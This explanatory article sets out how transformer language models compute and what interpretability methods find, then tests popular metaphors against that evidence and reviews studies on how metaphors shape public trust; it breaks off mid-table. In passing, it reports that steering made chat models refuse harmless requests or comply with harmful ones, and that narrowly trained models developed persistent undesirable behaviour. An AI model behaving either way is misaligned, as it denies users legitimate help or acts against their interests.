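# Everyday Metaphors for Language Models and What Interpretability Research Finds Inside Them

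## How a language model computes, and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In everyday metaphors, people describe a language model as a huge lookup table, autocomplete, a parrot, a compressed copy of the web, a system with an inner model of the world, or a mind. Each metaphor leads people to expect certain abilities and failures, and most also imply something about what happens inside the network. A lookup table, for instance, retrieves stored answers and cannot work out new ones.

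Researchers can test these implications, because anyone with a copy of a network can record every number inside it, change some of them and run it again. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability.

### From a prompt to the next token

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the computation starts from the vectors of the prompt's tokens. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

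The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in Solar Open 2. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It adds to it, twice. If h is the vector on arrival, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer.

The term Attn(h) comes from the layer's attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes a vector called a query, and for that position and each earlier one it computes a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head might give most of its weight to the word "keys" and so bring the information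 that the subject is plural to the last position, where it raises the probability of "are" over "is". Solar Open 2 computes 64 queries at every position in every layer.

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function (the original transformer sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. In Solar Open 2, the layer has many versions, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters for any one token.

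After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Because every component only adds, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLP layers contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this as central to interpretability work because it lets researchers isolate what one component contributed. But later components take the output of earlier ones as their input, so a change in layer 5 can alter what every layer above it adds.

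### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The numbers in these matrices are the model's parameters, and they come from training rather than being written by hand. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, training starts from random values. The model predicts the next word of a real text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

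This formula depends only on the network's output, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same error, even if their layers compute them differently. To continue "17 + 25 =", a network might recall a line from its training text or add the numbers. Both methods get the same score if they give "42" the same probability. Developers later train chat assistants on sample conversations and on ratings of their answers, and that training also scores the output. "It only predicts the next token" therefore correctly describes the original training goal, but not how the network meets it.

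Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. They also warn against assuming that a network uses a human method because its results look human. In their examples, image-recognition networks identified elephants more by the texture of their skin than by their shape, and certain fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

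### A table and a rule with the same answers

Two programs can add single digits in different ways. One looks up the answer in a list of 100 entries, from 0 + 0 = 0 to 9 + 9 = 18. The other starts at the first digit and counts up the number of steps given by the second digit. Both give the same answers to all 100 single-digit questions, so those answers can't show which program is running.

Neural networks can present the same problem. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes small networks that draw a picture of a skull by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Ordinary training produces a network that gets every pixel right, but the finished picture doesn't show how the network computes it. The network uses separate, tangled computations for the two halves of the skull, although one would expect a single computation that uses the skull's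 symmetry.

Three kinds of evidence can distinguish the table from the rule. The most familiar is the answer to a question outside the stored range. The table has no entry for 12 + 7, while counting still gives 19. This test is harder to run on language models because their training text covers much of the web, so researchers often cannot be sure that a question is new. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate the score. Success on new questions is evidence against a pure table, but it does not identify the rule, since a shortcut may also work on the new cases.

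A model's size is another clue to whether it adds by looking up answers in a table. A table for all pairs of n-digit numbers needs 10²ⁿ entries, which is 10,000 for two digits and a trillion for six. That is four times the number of parameters in Solar Open 2, so a model of that size that could reliably add any two six-digit numbers would not be using a plain list with at least one parameter per entry. The method taught in schools needs only a table of the 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and a network could also combine a table with a rule.

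The most direct evidence comes from changing a value partway through the calculation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. To test this, researchers run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations, the numbers computed at that location. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones. If these hold the partial sum, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A program that looks up each triple in a list of 1,000 answers computes no partial sum, so there is none to replace.

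One successful swap is weak evidence, because with these numbers a network that adds y and z first would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6 = 12). Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) runs this kind of test on a real language model, GPT-2 small, with numbers from 1 to 10. It compares competing hypotheses about which two numbers the model has combined at each layer, and uses the task to illustrate a common problem, that a hypothesis may be only partly faithful to the network.

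### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To investigate whether a layer represents the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, for example, a researcher runs the model on thousands of sentences, saves the layer's activations for each one, labels them "singular" or "plural", and trains the probe to predict the label. The most common kind of probe is linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the probe does well on new sentences, the property can be decoded from the activations.

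Part of that success may come from the probe itself. A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise, or compute the property from simpler information in the activations. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A small difference means the probe can learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

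Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k, and computes the internal values i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the middle value. A probe on the first value can recover i + j with perfect accuracy, but the network multiplies that value by zero, so changing it would not affect the output.

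Large models can develop such leftovers without anyone building them in. An activation may contain information from an earlier step that no later component uses. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A successful probe is a good reason to run an intervention, and Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses that interventions can test.

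### Interventions: patching, ablation and steering

In an intervention, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another, as in the addition example. They might record a layer's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and paste them into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the probability of "Paris" rises, the pasted activations carry information the model uses to name the city. Researchers can repeat this for each layer and position to find where in the network that information matters.

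Researchers can find a location that influences a model's behavior without finding the mechanism behind that behavior. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have had strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, then changed what it "knew" about the concept by editing a different place.

In ablation, researchers remove part of a model's computation and measure how much worse the model performs. They set a component's output to zero or to its average, or delete from the residual stream the direction that a probe relies on. A large drop in performance suggests that the model needed the missing part, provided that removing something random of the same size does less damage. A result with no drop is harder to interpret, because networks often hold several copies of the same information, and researchers have seen other components take over the work of a part they had switched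 off.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, combined probes with ablation on a task where the right answer is always known. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could partly recover how deeply nested a position was (the correlation with the true depth was 0.67) and, more weakly, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Deleting the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the two directions that best encoded distance did not reduce accuracy either, whereas deleting two random directions reduced it by about 20 percentage points. The models relied on a single attention link, from the closing bracket back to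 its partner. Cutting this link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 points, while cutting a randomly chosen link lowered it by 1.4.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions for depth and distance from the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. The attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 from a level near 1, so those directions do help the head attend to the correct bracket. An experiment that finds a direction unused therefore shows this only for the place where the researchers removed it.

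Full-size models also show a gap between what researchers can read and what they can control. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent the relation between a concept and a broader one. In two Llama models, the directions that revealed this relation also had a fairly strong effect on the predicted words. In Qwen3 14B, researchers could often read the relation reasonably well, but changing the model's activations along that direction affected the predictions only weakly.

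Pushing on a direction in this way is called steering. A common method is to average the activations over examples of one behaviour, subtract the average over examples of its opposite, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers have used it to make chat models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Successful steering shows that the direction influences the behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour by that route, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or activate a pathway that normal text never does.

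### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher using a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. Recording what each neuron responds to avoids this, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find better units without starting from a list of concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

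‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises having many or large active entries, with λ setting the balance. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, z might have 32,768 entries; in one common variant between 32 and 150 of them are active at a time. Each entry is a candidate feature. To label it, researchers or automated systems collect the passages that activate it most and look for what those passages have in common.

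The labels are less reliable than they look. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" but does not activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" has taken over its role there. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 percent of the features may almost never activate. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also produce substantially different sets of features, so it is hard to treat either set as the one the model itself uses. Because an autoencoder learns only to reconstruct activations, its features need the same causal test as properties found with a probe.

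### Attribution graphs

To see how features work together on a given prompt, researchers draw an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer language model. Researchers first train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it represents information as a small number of active features, but it is trained to reproduce what the MLP layers compute from their input. The researchers then replace the MLP layers with this substitute, run one prompt, and calculate how much each active feature directly raised or lowered each later feature and the final scores. After removing the weak connections, they have a diagram of steps from prompt to output, which people can read once the features have labels.

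Such a graph covers one prompt, and the model may handle a similar prompt differently. It also describes the substitute model, which only approximates the original, so the graph can miss some of the real computation. The method holds the attention weights fixed at the values they took on that prompt, so the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

For these reasons researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model, for example by suppressing a feature and checking whether the downstream features and the output change as the graph predicts. The same standard applies to any circuit, a set of connected components that is supposed to carry out a computation. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and the circuit should still produce the behaviour when researchers disrupt the rest of the model. Few circuits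 pass both tests completely and are still small enough to understand. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour.

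## The main metaphors and what each one claims

Researchers can test a metaphor with these methods only if it implies something definite about what happens inside a model. Some common metaphors do, but others describe only the training goal or the effect of a model's text on readers. People use "stochastic parrot" in all three ways.

### The lookup table

The best-known lookup table in this debate comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses by searching a list. The list holds every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side always answers sensibly. The number of such conversations is finite, so a very large team could in principle write them all down. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and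 types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To make the replies sound like one person's, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

Block used this example to argue against a view derived from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that view, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent. The machine can do this by searching a list of ready-made replies, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block therefore holds that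 whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The process need not resemble a human one, and he would accept Martians with a very different psychology as intelligent.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) traces the idea to a remark by John McCarthy in 1956 and disputes Block's conclusion. Instead of people writing the table, he argues, software could automatically convert a program that modelled a human mind into a list of all the replies the program would ever give. The table would then be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott sees no reason to grant mental states to one and deny them to the other. Ben-Yami raises a different objection in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not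 its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Calling a language model a giant lookup table implies that it looks up each reply and computes nothing new. The metaphor can't be literally true, since a table of all possible conversations would be far too large to build. A weaker version is that a model stores a great many answers and responds to a new question with the answer to a similar one.

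### Autocomplete

Autocomplete is the phone feature that suggests the next word as someone types. A column in the Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, calls language models "supercharged autocomplete engines", and many other writers use similar phrases.

The autocomplete comparison fits older language models well. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict pieces of text, and traces the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949. Engineers built some of the first language models in the early 1980s for tasks such as speech recognition and translation. Many of these were n-gram models, and "autocomplete" describes both their purpose and their method. They count how often runs of words occur in a large collection of text and predict the next word from the last few, usually five or fewer.

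For a transformer, the word describes only the original training goal, not the method. The Western Standard column infers the method from the goal. It explains that a model predicts one word after another from patterns in its training text, and concludes that the model contains "No rules, no logic". That doesn't follow, because a network can learn rules that help it predict well.

People also tend to assume that a system that writes one word at a time can't look further ahead. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model internally represents a word it will write later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, and whether that representation affects the words leading up to it.

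### The stochastic parrot

English speakers have used "parrot" for the bird since the 16th century, and soon afterwards began using it for a person who repeats words without understanding them, according to an account quoted in the linguistics blog Language Log's post *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*. "Stochastic" means random and refers to the random choice of each token.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper that coined the phrase "stochastic parrot", is mainly about the risks of large language models, including their environmental cost, the biases in their training data and the ease with which people mistake their output for meaningful text. The phrase appears in the explanation of this last risk. Readers interpret any text by building a partial picture of its author, even when there is none. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly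 stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

The argument behind this is that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that the training text contains only the forms. Bender and Alexander Koller made the same argument a year earlier with a story about an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable. The 2021 paper also cites experiments in which researchers removed superficial cues from language tests and showed that models had been relying on those cues.

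Unlike Block's machine, a parrot in this sense can produce sentences that nobody has written before, by stitching old pieces together in new ways. A new sentence is therefore evidence against a pure lookup table but not against a parrot. Evidence against the parrot metaphor has to be about how the model chooses the pieces.

### The blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), begins with a photocopier error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. To save memory, the copier's software had stored a single label for all three rooms because the labels looked alike, and it printed that label legibly in each room, although it was wrong for two of them.

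In a New Yorker essay, Chiang compares a language model to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. He argues that ChatGPT keeps much of the information on the web, but only as an approximation, which is hard to notice because ChatGPT writes in grammatical sentences. Chiang also suggests that the approximation makes ChatGPT look more intelligent, because paraphrasing makes it resemble a student who has understood the material. If it answered with exact quotations, it would seem like a slightly better search engine.

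In one sense, compression is an exact description of training. The training error −log p, with the logarithm in base 2, is roughly the number of bits a program needs to store the correct next token, so a token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.25 takes two bits. A model that predicts better can therefore compress its training text into a shorter file. Recovering the text exactly takes both the model and the stored bits, and the model alone can reproduce the text only approximately.

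But this is true of any good predictor, whatever method it uses. Chiang makes the related point that a program could best compress a file of arithmetic examples by working out the rules of arithmetic. The metaphor describes the inside of a model only if it means that the model holds reduced copies of particular passages.

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compares a language model to orange juice concentrate instead. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from juice, and generating text puts randomness back. Concentrate preserves what all such samples would have in common, whereas a JPEG preserves a rough version of one particular picture. A model that works like a JPEG should make mistakes like the copier's, in which details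 from similar passages replace one another. One that works like concentrate could also write a plausible page that resembles no single page on the web. The same model may make both kinds of error, so researchers have to decide which metaphor fits each behaviour separately.

### Simulator and role player

The same model can write as a pirate, a physician or a polite assistant. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as what it simulates. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, compares a chatbot to someone playing a part.

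The game of twenty questions illustrates the idea. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names the object. But if the player regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person playing the game would have chosen one object at the start, while the chatbot may only have kept its answers consistent.

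The metaphor implies that a model represents a character only to the extent that the text has defined it, and that a different prompt can bring out a different character. A single set of traits or goals that shaped the output whatever character the prompt assigned would be evidence against it. Developers train chat assistants to behave like one particular character, so a model might fit the metaphor less well after that training than before.

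### World model and mind

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions. Applied to a language model, the idea is that the network represents the state of whatever produced the text and uses this to predict what comes next. For example, a network trained on records of chess games might represent where each piece stands. This metaphor makes the most definite claim of any about the inside of a model, so researchers can test it most directly. If they change the represented position of a piece, the predicted moves should change to match.

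The comparison with a mind is much older than today's models. Block recalls a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by finding keywords such as "father" and returning a prepared question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field's name a marketing term and argues that it encourages the comparison. McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the name in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, where they also conjectured that a machine could be made to simulate every feature of intelligence.

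In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan warns that a chatbot can create the illusion of a thinking creature, and that users may then expect human-level performance on tasks where the system falls short. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise describing such systems by what people build and use them to do.

"Mind" is the vaguest of the metaphors. People who use it may mean that a model has something like beliefs, pursues goals, or has experiences. Researchers can look for a stored fact that a model uses in many different tasks, as a person uses a belief, but they have no agreed test for experience.

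The table lists what each metaphor implies about the inside of a model, and a finding that would count against it.

| Metaphor | What it implies about the inside | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Stored pairs of inputs and outputs, with no rule for other inputs | A partial result, such as a sum, that changes the answer as predicted when researchers replace it |
| Autocomplete | Statistics about which word follows which, and no representation of later words | A represented later word that affects the words the model writes before it |
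| Stochastic parrot | Statistics about how word sequences combine, and nothing that stands for what they are about | A representation of the situation in the text that the model uses to choose its words |
| Blurry JPEG | Reduced copies of passages from the training text | A general method that produces answers found in no passage |
| Simulator or role player | Characters that depend on the prompt, with no fixed one behind them | Traits or goals that shape the output whatever the role |
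| World model | A representation of the state behind the text, which the model uses | Changes to that representation, wherever researchers find it, that leave the output as it was |
| Mind | Beliefs and goals that the model uses across many tasks | Unrelated mechanisms that give conflicting answers to the same question in different wordings |

Most of these findings would count against a metaphor only for one model and one kind of task. The same network might retrieve the name of a capital city from storage but calculate a sum, so two metaphors can both be partly right.

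### How the parrot's authors read the phrase in 2026

Two researchers who co-wrote the 2021 paper have replied to critics this year, in different ways. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the original paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, points out in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026) that the phrase was about language models, not "AI". It was meant to name the error people make when they associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent system must be intelligent.

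This narrower scope matters because current products combine language models with search engines, calculators and other software. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, writes in *on flocks* that he is stepping back from the parrot comparison for agentic systems, which carry out tasks in many steps. But Mitchell's point does not settle what happens inside the language model. Fluency alone is poor evidence of intelligence, as Weizenbaum's program showed, though other evidence might still be good.

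Bender replies that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. If so, experiments on a model's internals could neither confirm nor refute it. This is true of some of what the phrase implies. For instance, whether a model's text expresses anyone's intention depends largely on what counts as an intention.

A description can still be inaccurate, however, and the original passage describes more than intentions. According to the passage, a model's text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, in "any model of the world" or in a picture of what the reader is thinking. The last two are partly claims about what the network represents. The paper also cites experiments as proof that models do not understand language, a claim that other results could weaken if experiments can support it.

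The passage's reason for its three denials is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the passage, notes the easy objection that much of the web consists of people doing exactly that. He answers that the text records only the outward form of these exchanges and not the intent behind them. Even so, to predict its training text well, a network may have to represent things the text never states outright, such as the position on a chessboard. The nature of the data alone therefore cannot establish what a network represents.

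The best defence of Bender's position rests on the word "grounded". Salvaggio would call a language model a model of its own closed world, built from the way people write, but distinguishes that world from the actual one. When a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, it still receives only text. On this reading, a network that tracked every chess piece from written moves would still have no contact with a board, and no finding about its activations would contradict the passage.

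That reading defends a weaker claim than the 2021 passage makes. The passage denies grounding in *any* model of the world and describes a system that combines word sequences by probability alone. If an intervention showed that a network used an internal representation of the board to choose its next move, that description would be wrong about that network, even if the representation had no link to a physical board. Bender's reply therefore defends the claims about intention and contact with the world, but not the denial of an internal world model.

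Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept, because developers tune chat models using people's ratings and so fit the text to an imagined reader. Researchers could also look for a representation of the reader inside the model and test whether the model uses it.

### Seven claims under one label

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) argues that the dispute continues because people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for at least seven different claims, so a critic who loses the argument about one can move to another without noticing. The essay names and judges each claim.

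| Name in the essay | Claim about language models | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They are Markov chains: they follow fixed statistics of which token comes after which | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Their skill is brittle pattern-matching that fails on unfamiliar inputs | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | They lack the kind of internal process that counts as reasoning | Ill or dead |
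| Frozen | They cannot really update their beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Ill |
| Social normative | Nobody can hold them to account for what they write | Caged but unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack a non-computational ingredient, such as a soul or consciousness | Unkillable |

According to the essay, the 2021 paper combined the optimization-artifact, unreasoning and social normative claims. Its authors have since taken different positions. A 2025 book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describes language models as "souped-up autocomplete", which *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* places close to the Markovian claim. Mitchell's recent work on autonomous agents, however, treats their abilities as well beyond parroting.

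The verdict on the Markovian claim is too simple. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A transformer that reads at most n tokens meets this definition if a "state" means the whole sequence of the last n tokens. The essay is right about the narrower claim that a transformer differs from an n-gram model. An n-gram model stores counts for the sequences in its training text, while a transformer computes its probabilities and can do so for sequences that never occurred there. The formal definition doesn't specify how the probabilities are computed, so calling a transformer a Markov chain in this sense doesn't imply that it is a parrot.

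Internal evidence bears most directly on the optimization-artifact and unreasoning claims. The essay cites research on world models against the first, along with expert-level results in contest and research mathematics. Success on new problems counts against the idea that the skill collapses outside familiar material. It is less relevant to the unreasoning claim, which concerns the process, so the essay relies on interpretability research there. Whether that research counts against the claim depends on which process a critic thinks reasoning requires. A critic who thinks it requires explicit symbols and rules, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does, can specify the internal operation they think is missing and researchers can look for it, but a critic who rejects every candidate in advance is now making the spiritual claim.

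The claim that a model is frozen depends on what counts as updating. A model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, but information in the prompt can change its answers. The essay counts this as updating, and also points to systems with external storage and to newer methods that change the parameters themselves. On goals, it cites experiments in which models trained on narrow tasks developed undesirable behaviour that persisted in other settings. This behaviour suggests something like a goal inside the model, but researchers would have to find the mechanism to tell a goal from a habit.

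No experiment on activations could settle the social normative claim, because a model could track the world accurately and reason without error even if nobody were accountable for what it writes. In a footnote, the 2021 paper raises the practical question of whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of its statements.

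## How metaphors change what people expect of a model

The parrot and the blurry JPEG come from papers and essays that few chatbot users have read. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the public's own comparisons by asking about 12,900 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, in twelve monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024, and told them that the question was about their own thinking and had no wrong answers. Software sorted the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the results by hand into 20 groups.

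The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Only 0.5% called AI a thief. There was no separate group for autocomplete or parrots, although one respondent wrote about a computer predicting the next word without understanding. The question was about AI in general, so some answers describe film robots rather than language models.

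The share of human-like metaphors in the answers rose by 34% over the period. People compared AI to a friend or a teacher more often, and to a computer or a search engine less often. To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model to check whether "he" or "she" was a more probable replacement for "AI" than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is more probable than "It is a teacher".

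Participants also rated how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Together, age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups explained another 3 percentage points, and adding scores for how warm, competent and human-like each answer made AI seem explained a further 6. For willingness to use AI, the corresponding figures were 10%, 2 points and 5 points. The choice of comparison therefore mattered less than what people emphasised in it. For example, one respondent compared AI to a dog that can be gentle but might suddenly bite, and another compared it to a dog learning tricks.

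These figures are correlations. Someone who already distrusts AI may choose "thief" for that reason, and losing work to image generators may lead an illustrator both to distrust AI and to call it a thief. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show which causes which.

### How many people picture a database

Someone's favourite comparison is weak evidence of how they think a chatbot works, and so is the first thing that comes to mind when they think of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) measured these first associations and found that 29% of US adults thought of chatbots and 3% of search engines.

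A poll by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research in August 2025 asked about the process directly. It covered 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, gives the answers to a question about what AI does when it responds to a prompt:

| What the AI is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
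| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

Two thirds of respondents chose a database or a script, both similar to Block's conversation machine. Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing guessing words. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% of all respondents said it read huge amounts of text, while a third said programmers wrote down rules.

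The re-analysis counts only the second answer in the table, the autocomplete description, as correct. A language model running on its own has no database of exact answers to consult, but some chatbots search the web before they reply, so the database answer is not always entirely wrong.

According to the re-analysis, people who picture a chatbot as a database are likely to trust it too much because they assume it retrieves verified facts. This is plausible, and only 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" refers to AI making things up. But the re-analysis doesn't compare trust between people who hold this picture and those who don't, so the link is a conjecture.

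### Experiments that assign the metaphor

To measure a metaphor's effect, researchers have to decide at random who hears it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups in November 2024. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The fourth group watched nothing. The videos differed in one section but had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data.

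Participants then rated to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and for emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings of bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, stayed close to 1 in every group. The overall effect persisted when the researchers excluded the five capacities the companion video referred to, so its viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what they heard. The machine and tool videos didn't measurably change these ratings.

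People who believed that a model had more of a mind did not trust its answers more. Trust in a model's outputs was lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77. But in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, warm and human-like metaphors were associated with higher trust. The two studies asked about trust in different ways, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that calling a chatbot a friend is enough to make people trust its answers.

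Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and also tested behaviour. Participants answered eight hard two-choice factual questions, each after reading a reply from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contained an explanation that contradicted itself. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but it did not clearly affect how often people agreed with Theta's answers, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups.

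The machine video had a narrower effect. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85% when Theta's explanation was consistent to 62% when it was not. Among people who had watched the machine video, the drop was larger, from 87% to 57%. They may have read the explanations more critically. But people can spot a contradiction without knowing the answer, and participants were no better at rejecting wrong answers than right ones. The study also measured only the immediate effect of one video. Even the short task with Theta lowered the cognitive ratings among people who had seen the companion video, from 5.83 to 5.41.

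*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when a system does better or worse than its metaphor suggests. The researchers asked 140 people to plan a holiday by chatting with a travel bot. They told some participants that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and others that it was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager. A control group heard no metaphor. The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, who did not know how the bot had been described to the participant. The researchers excluded anyone who suspected they were chatting with a human.

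The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The last row comes from a separate study, in which 80 people read a description of the bot but did not use it.

| Measure | Competent metaphor | Less competent metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Ease of use, after the chat | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Willingness to keep using the bot | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 3.69 | 4.39 |
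| Willingness to try it, from the description alone | 2.95 | 1.50 |

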